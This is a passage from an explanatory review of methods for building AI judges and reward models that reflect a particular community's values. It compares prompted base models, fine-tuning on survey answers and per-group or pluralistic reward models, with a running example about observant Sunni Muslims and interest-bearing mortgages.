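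| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.21 | 16.56 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.34 | 27.61 |

Centaur scored 8.54, better than the Llama 3.1 70B base model it came from but only about half as well as the ordinary assistant version. It beat the base model by keeping that model's ability to predict divided opinions, while the assistant did best on questions where people agreed.

How a researcher reads a judge's verdict also affects the comparison. Hu and colleagues used the probabilities of the answer letters for base models, but asked instruction-tuned models to state percentages, such as 70% for A and 30% for B. When they used letter probabilities for the instruction-tuned models too, the scores were much lower, often below zero. Occhipinti and colleagues used only letter probabilities, so they may have underestimated their instruction-tuned judges. A developer could ask an assistant what percentage of observant Sunni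 Muslims would prefer each answer, then use the stated figures to train a reward model.

Religious groups were especially difficult to represent. Five of the strongest models, all assistants, scored 9.91 points lower when answering for people with a particular level of religious observance than for the general population. The drop was 4.83 points for groups defined by religious affiliation and 1.24 for those defined by gender. Hu and colleagues had chosen questions on which groups differed most, so the drops would probably be smaller on ordinary questions. They did not report this breakdown for base models, so it is unclear whether a base model would represent a religious community better.

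### Practical limits

Base models follow instructions poorly. When Sorensen and colleagues asked models to write answers that met a simple description, less than 20% of the base models' answers were valid, compared with more than 70% for instruction-tuned models. Reading the verdict from answer letters avoids much of this problem, but a base model may still fail to apply a long description of a community's values or a rule that values come before style.

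This method also doesn't let the judge reason before giving its verdict. That may not matter much when the task is to predict what people think. In Hu and colleagues' tests, reasoning before answering lowered GPT-4.1's score from 34.55 to 33.11 and made almost no difference to DeepSeek-V3's.

Base models aren't neutral either. When the prompt didn't specify a group, the base models in Occhipinti and colleagues' study generally agreed most with the oldest annotators, while most instruction-tuned judges agreed most with the youngest. A developer who switches to a base model may therefore replace one default outlook with another.

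The main obstacle to using base models as judges is getting access to them. Sorensen and colleagues note that companies often restrict access to the base versions of their proprietary models, and Binz and colleagues could not test the largest recent Qwen models because no base versions were available. Most developers must therefore choose between a smaller base model and a much stronger assistant. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.90, while the best assistant, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80.

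## Fine-tuning on a community's own judgments

Centaur learned to predict people from their behavior in experiments, and a judge could learn a community's values from its members' judgments in the same way. The rationale is that ordinary text seldom contains a group's outlook in a usable form, so a model has to learn it from the group's own data. People rarely say who they are when they give an opinion, and some groups write far more online than others. A model may have read a great deal by observant Muslims without learning how many of them would accept an interest-bearing mortgage. If so, no prompt can elicit that knowledge, but fine-tuning on a few thousand of their judgments might supply it.

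Two systems from 2022 are early examples. Jury learning predicts how each annotator would label a text, so a developer can choose whose votes count. CommunityLM trained separate language models on tweets by Republicans and Democrats, then inferred each community's attitudes from the text its model produced.

### From labels to a trained judge

The developer first collects judgments from community members and records each case, the verdict, and either the group or the individual who gave it. Survey organizations also give each respondent a weight, so that people from under-represented parts of the population count more.

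Next comes the choice of target, which is what the model should learn to predict. In the mortgage example, the target could be answer A, because most members prefer it, or it could be the actual split of 70% for A and 30% for B. With a single answer as the target, the loss, or training penalty, is −log p(A), as for a base model. With the split as the target, the usual loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

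loss = sum over the answers of h(k) × log(h(k) / p(k))

Here h(k) is the share of members who chose answer k, and p(k) is the probability the judge assigns to it. The two losses favor very different judges.

| Judge's probability for A | Loss with A as the target | Loss with 70/30 as the target |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 70% | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.32 |

Training on the single answer keeps raising the judge's confidence past 70% until it is certain, while training on the split stops raising it at 70%. Training on all 100 verdicts as separate examples has the same effect as training on the split, but the model has to process many more examples.

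The last step adjusts the model's weights, usually through low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model stores most of its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W as it was and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

W′ = W + (α / r) × U × V

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, U has 4,096 rows and r columns, and V has r rows and 4,096 columns. The rank r limits how complex the change can be, and α sets its strength. At a rank of 8, U and V together contain 65,536 numbers, 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W. Training changes only U and V, so a developer can use one copy of the model for all communities and keep a small adapter for each.

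Fine-tuning at a higher rank can make up for using a smaller model. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) fine-tuned 14 models on the 160 psychology experiments used to train Centaur. A model with 0.6 billion parameters and a rank of 64 predicted the behaviour of new participants in those experiments as well as one with 14 billion parameters and a rank of 4.

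### Training on a group's survey answers

The strongest evidence for fine-tuning comes from *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025), which introduces SubPOP, a dataset built from American opinion surveys. Its training set has 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center and covers 22 groups, defined by traits such as region, income, party and religion. Including its test questions, SubPOP contains about 70,000 distributions, each showing how one group answered one question.

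Suh and colleagues trained four base models with LoRA at rank 8. Each prompt named a group and gave a question, and the models learned to match the group's answers under the Kullback-Leibler loss. Suh and colleagues tested the models on about 500 other Pew questions, chosen because groups disagree about them, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs. The table shows the earth mover's distance between the models' answers and people's, where lower is better. For each model, the prompted rows use the best of four kinds of prompt, one of which included five examples of the group's answers.

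| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, prompted | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
| Pew, fine-tuned | 0.106 | 0.102 | 0.096 | 0.094 |
| General Social Survey, prompted | 0.206 | 0.194 | 0.175 | 0.160 |
| General Social Survey, fine-tuned | 0.121 | 0.113 | 0.115 | 0.096 |

Suh and colleagues give the reduction as 32% to 46%, but the scores in the table give 32% to 42%. A perfect score of zero isn't realistic, because surveying different people from the same group would give slightly different answers. Suh and colleagues estimate that this variation alone produces a distance of about 0.03. Fine-tuning closed almost half the gap between Llama 2 7B's original score and 0.03.

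Training Llama 2 7B on the full distribution of each group's answers reduced its distance on the Pew questions from 0.173 to 0.106, while training it on only the most common answer reduced the distance to just 0.163. Starting from an assistant instead of a base model made little difference on the Pew questions (0.109), but the assistant did clearly worse on the General Social Survey (0.148 against 0.121).

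Training on a community's writing was much less effective than training on its answers. Suh and colleagues also tested Modular Pluralism, which, like CommunityLM, uses models trained on different communities' texts. These models comment on the question, and another model picks the most fitting comment and uses it to answer. This method found the most common answer more often than a plain prompt did, but its distance on the Pew questions was 0.285, worse than the 0.178 from giving every option the same probability. The final answers came from an older assistant, whose overconfidence may explain part of the failure.

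### New groups and small groups

Fine-tuning also helped with groups that were absent from the training data. SubPOP's training part has no data by age, yet fine-tuning closed 38% to 55% of the gap for the four age groups. It closed 37% for Roman Catholics, who were also absent, and 30% for Orthodox Christians.

Some of these gains could have come from a general improvement at answering survey questions, since Llama 2 7B was hardly better than a uniform guess before fine-tuning. Suh and colleagues therefore compared each group's real answers with the model's answers when the prompt named a different group. Among people, opinions differ more between groups whose education levels are further apart. The fine-tuned model reproduced this pattern across six levels of education after training on only two, while the original model did not. This shows that fine-tuning taught the model something about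 how groups differ.

Muslims were among the 22 groups in training, but the results for them were less accurate. Llama 2 7B's distance fell from 0.202 to 0.159 for Muslims and from 0.176 to 0.097 for White Americans. Much of the remaining error may come from the survey. Only 0.7% of respondents in one typical Pew survey were Muslim, and with so few people, chance alone produces a distance of about 0.089. A developer who wants a faithful judge for a small community would have to survey more of its members, because adding questions would not reduce the uncertainty in each answer.

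### Training on individual ratings

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, reached a much less hopeful conclusion. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict how a particular person would rate a text. The data came from five earlier studies, in which 2,614 annotators gave 147,648 ratings of how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. The model took one of four inputs: the text alone; the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education; the text with the annotator's ID number; or the text with both. They trained each version 30 times and averaged the results.

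Demographic details slightly improved the model's predictions on new texts rated by people it had seen in training, and the rater's identification number improved them far more. Once the model had the number, the details added almost nothing. For people the model had never seen, the details gave no meaningful advantage over the text alone.

The small benefit in the first test was misleading. Some annotators had a combination of details that nobody else shared. For example, only one annotator was a White, non-binary person aged 35 to 39 with a graduate degree. For these people, the details worked as a second identification number. They showed the largest benefit, while people with common combinations showed no consistent benefit. Orlikowski and colleagues conclude that the model had learned about particular people, not their groups. They say that unusual backgrounds may instead shape people's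 ratings more strongly, but consider this less likely because the identification numbers worked so well.

### Why the two results differ

The main reason is probably that some studies predicted individual verdicts while others predicted groups' approval rates, and knowing someone's group can help much more with the second task. Suppose 60% of one group approve of an answer, compared with 40% of another group of the same size. A judge that doesn't know someone's group can predict that person's verdict correctly only 50% of the time. Knowing the group raises this to only 60%, because group membership explains just 4% of the variation in individual verdicts. But when the judge predicts each group's approval rate, knowing the group reduces its error from 10 percentage points to zero.

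Real differences are often about this small. Orlikowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which annotators' characteristics explained less than 10% of the variation in such ratings. They also suggest that results for whole groups might differ from theirs.

The questions and group traits differed too. Suh and colleagues tested their models on disputed social questions and included party, ideology and religion among the traits. The rating tasks included many emails and tweets that have little to do with politics or faith, and the profiles didn't include the raters' politics or religion. A person's religion probably predicts their view of a mortgage better than their age predicts whether they find an email polite.

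Orlikowski and colleagues made the stricter comparison. They compared two fine-tuned models, one with demographic details and one without, which isolates what the details contribute. Suh and colleagues' headline figure compares a fine-tuned model with one that had not been fine-tuned, so it includes everything the model learned about answering surveys. A direct test would combine the two approaches. It would group the text ratings by religion or party, train on each group's distribution of ratings with and without the group's name, and test on members whose ratings were not used in training.

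These results suggest one design for a judge that represents a group and another for a judge that represents known individuals. If the judge applies the values of observant Sunni Muslims as a group, the developer should train it on the share of members who prefer each answer and name the group in the prompt. This doesn't require knowing who gave which verdict. If the judge stands in for a known panel of 100 members, it should learn from each person's record. It could then predict which 30 would accept the mortgage and count the votes, as in jury learning. Orlikowski and colleagues found that models given raters' identification numbers also came closest to the real spread of ratings on texts that people disagreed about. Neither design would let a judge infer a new member's verdict from their age and education.

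### Joint training on individuals and populations

A new person is easier to predict when the model has a record of what they have said or done. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained a model called Chiron on individuals and populations together. They started from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, added LoRA adapters and minimized three losses at once:

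total loss = individual loss + 8 × trait loss + population loss

The individual loss is the usual negative log-probability of a person's real answers, given their other answers or their writing. The trait loss measures errors in scoring the person on 109 psychological traits and values. The population loss trains the model to produce the varied answers that people gave in the same experiment.

The individual part used about 1.07 million answers from 192,179 records, including World Values Survey responses. The population part used 63 experiments, but researchers seldom publish each participant's answers. Ye and colleagues therefore edited answers written by language models until their averages, spread and experimental effects matched the published results. This gave them 23,191 simulated respondents.

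Chiron correctly predicted new people's answers to familiar kinds of questions 52.2% of the time, compared with 42.5% for the best of four other models, which included GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. On four questionnaires left out of its prediction training, its lead shrank to about two points, 39.1% against 37.0%. Three of those four questionnaires appear among the sources for Chiron's trait scores, so even this test was not entirely new to the model.

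Chiron also predicted the distribution of a population's answers more accurately than the other models. Across 15 new experiments, its error was 0.076, compared with 0.125 to 0.164 for the others. The frontier models gave answers that were too uniform, which made the experiments' effects look much larger than they were.

Ye and colleagues used the same jointly trained model in all their main comparisons, so those comparisons don't show whether training on individuals and populations together works better than training on each separately. The more useful result for a judge is that a model can learn to use the record of someone who wasn't in its training data. This fits with Orlikowski and colleagues' finding, because Chiron's records contain people's answers and writing instead of a short list of demographic details.

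### Training on the values of a country

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these projects to a chatbot's ordinary work. It turned survey answers into about 500,000 pairs of chatbot replies for 20 countries, using 100 representative respondents from each. A language model read a respondent's demographic details and answers to related questions, such as how important family and work are. It then wrote a realistic request for advice, one reply that fitted the respondent's answers, and another that took a contrasting position.

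Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B separately for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, with about 18,000 pairs for each country. They used Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, which learns from pairs without a separate reward model:

loss = −log σ(β × [Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected)])

Here Δ is the change in a reply's log-probability since training began, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with β × Δ in place of a reward model's score. A developer can calculate this score for any reply, so the fine-tuned model could in principle also serve as a judge.

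The test used 900 dilemmas on questions such as whether bonuses should reward merit. An AI judge scored the models' answers on nine cultural dimensions, and Agarwal and colleagues compared the averages with each country's profile in GLOBE, a study of about 17,300 middle managers. Fine-tuning reduced the average error by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). Naming the country in the prompt reduced it by 1.4% to 6.3%, which was not statistically significant. In a separate comparison for India, pairs based on survey answers reduced the error by 18.1% and pairs based on invented personas by 7.0%, so the real respondents' answers contributed to the improvement.

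People from three of the countries then compared replies without knowing which model had written them, and chose the one more typical of their country's values. The fine-tuned model's reply had a 72% chance of beating the original model's in India and 71% in Japan. In Brazil the chance was 58%, which was not significantly better than even. The researchers had selected the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so the preference would probably be weaker on ordinary questions.

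The fine-tuned models were also much more alike than the countries they represented. They kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries' real profiles, or 30% when Agarwal and colleagues trained them to imitate the preferred replies instead of using DPO. Some of each model's improvement may therefore come from a shift all five shared. Scoring the Indian model against Japan's profile, and the Japanese model against India's, would show how much each had learned about its own country.

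### From survey answers to verdicts

Predicting a survey answer is a different task from judging a reply to a user's question. Survey respondents choose from a few short options the one closest to their own view, while chatbot replies also differ in accuracy, tone, length and how well they address the user's situation. Someone who tells a pollster that interest is forbidden might still prefer one reply because the other reads like a scolding. PLURAL's replies look like a chatbot's, but no community member chose between them. A language model inferred the preference from the survey. Survey answers may be a weak guide to particular situations, as Yao and colleagues found with value questionnaires.

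Fine-tuned models also tend to do worse when the task changes. All 14 of Oh and Gobet's models beat the best untrained model at predicting new people in familiar experiments, but only three did so in new experiments. Larger models transferred better. A judge fine-tuned on survey answers might therefore predict new members' answers well but still fail at comparing chatbot replies. It is safer to fine-tune the judge on members' verdicts on pairs of replies.

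The amount of data needed depends on the method.

| Study | Training data | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 3,229 questions, each answered by up to 22 groups | A group's survey answers |
| Orlikowski and colleagues | About 70% of 147,648 ratings | One person's rating of a text |
| Ye and colleagues | About 1.07 million answers, plus 23,191 simulated respondents | A person's or a population's answers |
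| Agarwal and colleagues | About 18,000 pairs per country | Replies that fit a country's values |

Fine-tuning on a random quarter of SubPOP produced 72% to 78% of the improvement from the full set. But that quarter still contains about 800 questions per group, each answered by enough members to give a reliable distribution.

Two other studies fine-tuned judges directly, but on general preferences rather than a community's values. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. With 256 labels from each dataset, LoRA fine-tuning improved one of four judges by 1.9 points, barely changed two and made the fourth 2.1 points worse. With the full training set of about 37,500 pairs, the gains ranged from 1.6 to 9.2 points.

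They also tried a method that leaves the judge's weights unchanged. The judge first compares the two answers on 87 qualities, such as clarity and level of detail, and a simple statistical model then learns how much each quality should count. With 256 labels per dataset, this improved all four judges by 1.7 to 4.1 points. Full fine-tuning on all the data worked better for three of them. A community with only a few hundred judgments might do best with this method, though it would probably need to add qualities that matter to its members, such as whether an answer respects the ban on interest.

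Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) used an even smaller adapter in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*. They put 32 artificial tokens in front of the judge's prompt and trained only the numbers that represent them, using 9,615 chatbot replies that people had rated for bias, toxicity and personalization. Agreement with human ratings rose for all four judges on all three measures. Giving the judge the annotators' full written guidelines also helped a lot in some cases, raising one judge's agreement on toxicity from −0.40 to 0.76, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Developers should therefore try better instructions before they pay for training.

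The training target was the rounded average of three people's ratings, which discards disagreement. If two annotators give a reply 1 and the third gives it 5, the judge learns to predict 2, a rating nobody chose. A developer who averaged a religious community's judgments before training would lose its disagreements in the same way. Distinctive cases may also be too rare to influence the judge much. If one case in ten is distinctive, 256 labels would include only about 26.

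## Separate reward models for separate groups

Averaging also happens when a developer fits one reward model to everyone's judgments. The case for separate reward models is that pooling can erase a minority's preferences even when every judgment is faithful. A better judge can't prevent this, because it happens after the judging is done.

Suppose a developer collects 100 verdicts on the mortgage question, 90 from the general public and 10 from observant Sunni Muslims. In the proportions used earlier, 72 of the public and 3 of the Muslims prefer answer B, so B wins 75 to 25 and the reward model scores it about 1.10 above A. If a chatbot started out giving both answers equally often, then after training at β = 3 it would give B more than 96% of the time, to Muslims as well as everyone else. Even if the developer collected equal numbers of verdicts from the two groups, B would still win 55 to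 45, because the public is more united. A reward model fitted only to the Muslims' verdicts would favor A.

### What a shared reward favors

Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey that a single reward model, given unlimited data and complete freedom in setting scores, ranks answers by their Borda score. An answer's Borda score is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over the alternatives, so the ranking doesn't simply follow the majority.

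Suppose a third answer, C, only advises the user to speak to an imam and a mortgage adviser. Of 100 people, 51 rank the answers A > C > B, 40 rank them B > C > A, and 9 rank them C > B > A. A beats each alternative by 51 to 49, so its Borda score is 51%. C beats B by 60 to 40 and loses to A by 49 to 51, so its score averages 54.5% and it takes first place. The rule favors answers that few people strongly object to, and critics say this gives bland answers an advantage over distinctive ones. A group's own reward model has the same tendency when the group is divided.

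This matters for religious groups in particular. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that training on human feedback made models reflect the opinions of liberal, richer and more educated people more, and those of older and religious adults less. A developer could instead keep one reward model and name the group in its input, but in Elle's tests this hardly changed the models' agreement with the group.

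### Known groups and clusters

The simplest design is to sort the verdicts by group and fit a reward model to each set. With LoRA adapters, many reward models take up little storage, but collecting enough verdicts to train each one is expensive.

Groups also overlap. A Hanafi woman of Pakistani background in Norway belongs to a school of law, a national community, a sex and an age group, and each could affect her verdict differently. A separate reward model for every combination would have little data to train on. Seven countries, four schools of law, two sexes and three age groups make 168 combinations, so 10,000 verdicts would leave about 60 for each. Groups may also benefit unequally from equal amounts of training, since *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) found larger gains for Democrats than for Republicans and for women than for men.

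With clustering, researchers don't have to choose the groups in advance. MaxMin-RLHF, a method that Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, is an early example. It starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices. It then refits each reward model to its annotators and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing. Finally, it trains one language model to maximize the lowest average score that any of the reward models gives it.

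That last step protects the worst-served cluster but still produces a single chatbot for everyone. It also assumes that the clusters' scores are on the same scale, which comparisons between answers can't guarantee. If one cluster matched a particular community, a developer who wanted a judge for that community could skip this step and use the cluster's reward model directly. There may be no such match, since the clusters that Sorensen and colleagues found in ratings of toxic replies cut across every demographic group.

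Clustering requires a record of each annotator's choices, but nobody has to state their religion. A new user must supply some judgments before the system can place them in a cluster.

### Fitting rewards to the split of opinion

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) reject fixed groups. They argue that people's preferences change with context, and that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Their method needs only the share of people who preferred each answer, without group labels or a record of who gave which verdict.

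The method fits a small set of reward models, each with a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers:

share of people who prefer A to B = total weight of the reward models that score A above B

The same weights have to work for every question. Suppose 70% of members reject an interest-bearing mortgage and 40% reject an interest-bearing student loan. Three reward models could match both figures if one with a weight of 0.4 rejects both loans, one with a weight of 0.3 rejects only the mortgage, and one with a weight of 0.3 accepts both.

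The error is the squared difference between the two sides of the equation, averaged over pairs. A single reward model has to score one answer above the other, so on the mortgage question it counts as 100% for A, an error of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. Adding a few more models reduces the error quickly, for the same reason that a small poll can be informative. If a developer could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen people, the expected error would be at most 1/(4k), so 25 models would bring it down to 0.01 or less. But nobody can observe a person's complete preferences, and the paper proves that no efficient method can always find a perfectly calibrated set of models (unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt).

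Halpern and colleagues therefore build the set one model at a time. The first reward model learns to predict the vote shares. Each later model trains on the remaining error, and the procedure then readjusts all the weights. They tested this with Llama 3 8B on four datasets in which several annotators, or in one case several models, had judged the same answers. Sets of two to four reward models matched the votes on new questions better than the best possible single model that always backs the majority. The gains tapered off at around six models.

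A single Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 70% share. The advantage of several reward models comes later, when the developer trains a chatbot on each. Choosing among these chatbots according to their weights could keep the answers close to a 70/30 split, while training on the single reward model would push the answers towards A.

A more serious problem for a religious group is that vote shares don't show who holds which views. The figures for the two loans would also fit a population in which 10% reject both, 60% reject only the mortgage and 30% reject only the student loan. The paper acknowledges that the real groups can't be recovered from such data. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model can match the overall split of opinion while misrepresenting particular groups. If the votes come from the general public, there might be no reward model that reflects the views of observant Muslims. The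 method is better suited to votes from members alone, because it could then represent the disagreement between the 70 and the 30.

The paper also shows that a developer can remove reward models that disagree unusually often with the population and lose little calibration. This keeps out extreme views, but a small religious minority might look extreme by the same measure.

Training doesn't require people's identities, so the method suits those who don't want a company to record their religion. The problem of identifying users returns when the chatbot is in use, since something has to determine which reward model's chatbot answers. Halpern and colleagues suggest matching it to the preferences a user has stated, showing several answers, or choosing at random according to the weights. None of these requires the user to name a religion, but the last two don't tailor the answer to the user.

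### Mixing rewards for each person

Another design handles overlapping groups by treating each person as a mixture. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, builds on methods that learn a few shared reward functions and then find how much each one counts for a given person:

person's score for an answer = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + ...

Suppose r₁ rewards avoiding interest and r₂ rewards giving the family a settled home. Answer A scores 2 and −1 on these, and answer B scores −1 and 2. Someone with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gives A 1.1 and B −0.1, so they prefer A. Someone with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 gives A 0.2 and B 0.8. They can belong to the same mosque without sharing a reward model. (Reward functions learned from real data seldom have such clear meanings.)

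Only the weights have to be estimated for each person, which takes little data. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough. To represent a community, a developer could fit weights for a panel of its members and have their reward models vote on each pair of answers.

Freedman's own test shows only that the procedure works when its assumptions hold. It used simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with six moral dimensions and weights chosen by hand. After 20 comparisons per person, the estimated reward models ordered 86% to 91% of answer pairs the same way as the true models. The voting rule mattered more when a panel mixed people from different centuries. Single-century panels chose the same winner under all four voting rules in seven of nine cases, while mixed panels did so in one of three.

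### Adapting a global reward model

A group with few verdicts could also start from a reward model trained on everyone else's. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Deepak et al., 2026) takes a reward model trained on broad preference data, called the global model, and adapts it to one country at a time. Unlike Group Preference Optimization, which adds a separate network, this method produces an ordinary reward model that a developer can use in standard training.

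The data come from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from many countries scored chatbots' replies. The method, SCPO, has three steps:

1. The global model scores both replies in each pair that a country's participants compared.
2. A filter removes the pair if the global model already gives the participant's choice a high enough probability. With a threshold of 0.5, only outright disagreements remain, about 41% of the data for one of the two global models tested. With a threshold of 0.7, some weak agreements remain too, for a total of about 58%.
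3. The global model is trained further on the remaining pairs, each with its own weight.

The weight is

W = min(exp((r(y+) − r(y−)) / β), 1)

where y+ is the reply the participant preferred, y− is the other one, and r is the global model's score. Here β controls how quickly the weight falls as disagreement grows. If the participant preferred a reply that the global model scored 1 over one that it scored 2, and β is 1, the weight is exp(−1) = 0.37. If the scores were 1 and 5, the weight would be 0.02. Pairs on which the global model agrees with the participant keep a weight of 1.

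Oh and colleagues give strong disagreements less weight because they are more likely to be mistakes or extreme opinions. The most divergent replies in PRISM include one that ends in stray program code and another written as a rambling, foul-mouthed story. The pairs that keep most of their weight often differ in tone, style or depth.

The mortgage example shows why the filter and the weights must be used together. A global model fitted to the public's verdicts scores B 1.39 above A. The 70 members' verdicts for A then get a weight of 0.25 each, or 17.5 in total, while the 30 for B keep their full weight. Weighting alone would therefore train the group's reward model to prefer B. The filter prevents this by removing the 30 verdicts for B, which match the global model's ranking, but this also removes the only evidence that the group is divided.

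The results are consistent with this. The table shows average accuracy over seven countries (Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada) for a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project.

| Reward model | All test pairs | Country-specific pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Global model | 58.6% | 0% by definition |
| Plain fine-tuning on the country's data | 62.1% | 27.4% |
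| Filter only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Weights only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Filter and weights, default settings | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Filter and weights, tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% |

The country-specific pairs are those where the participant's choice differs from the global model's, so the global model gets all of them wrong, while random guessing would get half right. Together, the two columns imply that, on the pairs the global model got right, plain fine-tuning was right about 87% of the time and the tuned method about 88%. Both reward models still mostly follow the global model.

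### Whether a high country-specific score is good

Oh and colleagues don't treat a higher score on the country-specific pairs as necessarily better, because a reward model that does well on them and badly overall may have become skewed towards divergent or biased opinions and lost values that the country shares with others. The version with only the filter is right on 63.0% of the country-specific pairs but wrong on more than half of all pairs.

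The opposing reading is that these pairs are the distinctive cases for which a country needs its own reward model. The tuned method scored 28.7% on them, siding with the global model against the participants on the other 71%. The default settings scored 12 points higher on these pairs and only 0.7 points lower overall, so on this reading they would be the better choice for a faithful judge.

However, a participant who disagrees with the global model may also disagree with most of their country. Suppose 100 people answer each of ten questions. On nine of them, 80 people agree with the global model, and on the tenth, 70 disagree. The country-specific pairs then consist of 180 verdicts from people in the national minority and 70 from people in the majority. A reward model that followed the country's majority on every question would get only those 70 right, a score of 28%. The tuned method's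 28.7% could therefore come from a faithful reward model or from one that has learned very little about the country.

Having more people rate the same replies would settle this. PRISM's participants scored replies in their own conversations, so we can't tell from the data whether their compatriots would have agreed. In one Chilean pair, the participant scored the two replies 94 and 93, a gap too small to be good evidence of a cultural difference. Oh and colleagues say that the country-specific pairs should not be taken to represent authentic cultural values.

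The overall gain is also fragile. With default settings, the full method beat plain fine-tuning by only 0.6 points. Tuned settings added another 0.7, but they seem to have been chosen using scores on the same test pairs, which would inflate the result. With Tülu 3, a larger and newer reward model, the gain disappeared. Plain fine-tuning scored 62.9%, weights alone 63.0%, and the full method 61.4% to 61.8%. Some countries also had only a few dozen participants, 15% of whom went into the test set, so a country with 30 participants would be represented by four or five people.

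With the weights in place, the filter scored 63.7%, while removing the same number of pairs at random scored 60.3%, so the filter did more than shrink the training set. But the researchers don't report testing one country's reward model on another country's pairs, so it's unclear how much of the gain is specific to the country.

In a second test, the researchers compared the scores that reward models gave to survey answers with the share of each country's respondents who chose each answer. Similarity averaged 89.7% for SCPO, 83.0% for the global model and 83.3% for Group Preference Optimization. The test covered only Chile, Australia, Mexico and Canada, which the researchers selected partly because SCPO had done best there in the first test. In Australia, SCPO did slightly worse than the global model.

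Using countries as groups brings back the problem of overlap, since a national average can hide the preferences of minorities within the country. The training data were also entirely in English, so a reward model for Mexico may not reflect what Mexicans prefer in Spanish.

### Reward models trained on cultural norms

Some developers train one reward model or judge for many cultures and have it work out which culture's standards apply. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, built CARB, a benchmark for this. It has 8,576 questions covering ten cultures, each with its own language, and four subjects: common knowledge, values, safety and language. The reward model picks the best of four answers, so guessing would score 25%.

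Language models wrote the answers, using reference material about the right culture for the correct answer and material that didn't match for the wrong ones. The best model tested, Qwen3 235B, scored 76.5% as a prompted judge, while the best reward model that gives numerical scores reached 73.0%. Values were the hardest subject. Weaker models reacted more to rewording, a change of language or the removal of the culture's name than to a change in the cultural content.

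To correct this, Zhang and colleagues trained judges to write criteria suited to the culture before giving a verdict. The training rewarded a judge for choosing the right answer and for writing criteria that made the right answer more likely. On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of the benchmark, accuracy rose from 62.6% to 78.8% for a judge with 7 billion parameters, and from 71.4% to 84.3% for one with 32 billion.

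The training data probably account for most of that gain. A rival 7B judge rose from 54.6% to 75.5% when the researchers retrained it on the same data, so the new method's advantage was only 3.3 points. The data mixed two existing collections of preference annotations, HelpSteer3 and CARE, with examples the researchers prepared. The benchmark checked the judges against reference material rather than the verdicts of a defined community.

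*CRISP* is even further from members' own judgments because its preferences come from GPT-5.6 Sol. It took about 1,600 norms from three datasets collected by other researchers and used language models to turn them into social situations in 19 cultures without stating the norm. Other models wrote responses, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was shown the norm, scored each one from 1 to 5. *CRISP* then trained two small reward models on pairs of responses with different scores. On 100 responses, two human annotators, who also saw the norm, agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol about as well as with each other.

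The main test was best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks one. The table shows the average quality of the chosen response when N was 16, on the developers' own test (NormCompass, scored from 1 to 5) and on a separate test (CultureForest).

| Reward model | NormCompass | CultureForest |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.60 | 56.9 |
| General, 4B (Skywork) | 3.71 | 55.4 |
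| General, 27B (QRM) | 3.80 | 56.2 |
| General, 70B (INF-ORM) | 3.83 | 55.4 |
| CRISP, 0.6B | 3.87 | 58.9 |
| CRISP, 4B | 3.92 | 60.2 |

CRISP's small reward models beat general ones more than ten times their size. The CultureForest result is stronger evidence than the NormCompass result, because GPT-5.6 Sol supplied both the training scores and the NormCompass scores. On CultureForest, all seven general reward models did worse than picking a response at random.

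One likely reason is that general reward models mistake politeness for cultural fit. In one situation, colleagues in Germany give someone a farewell present. The norm is to open it in front of them, but general reward models preferred a response that thanked everyone warmly and saved the present for later. CRISP chose the response that followed the norm.

The reward model also worked as a training signal, though unevenly. Training Qwen3 4B with CRISP's scores raised its NormCompass result from 3.27 to 3.69 and its CultureForest result from 56.2 to 57.6. Training it with a general reward model of the same size raised its NormCompass result to 3.52 but cut its CultureForest result to 24.0. For the larger Qwen3 8B, CRISP improved the NormCompass result and left the CultureForest result unchanged.

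A community could keep the situations CRISP's developers wrote and replace GPT-5.6 Sol's scores with its own members' verdicts. This would also test whether the norms are accurate, since some Germans may prefer the colleague who opens the present at home.

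## Whether prompting can match training

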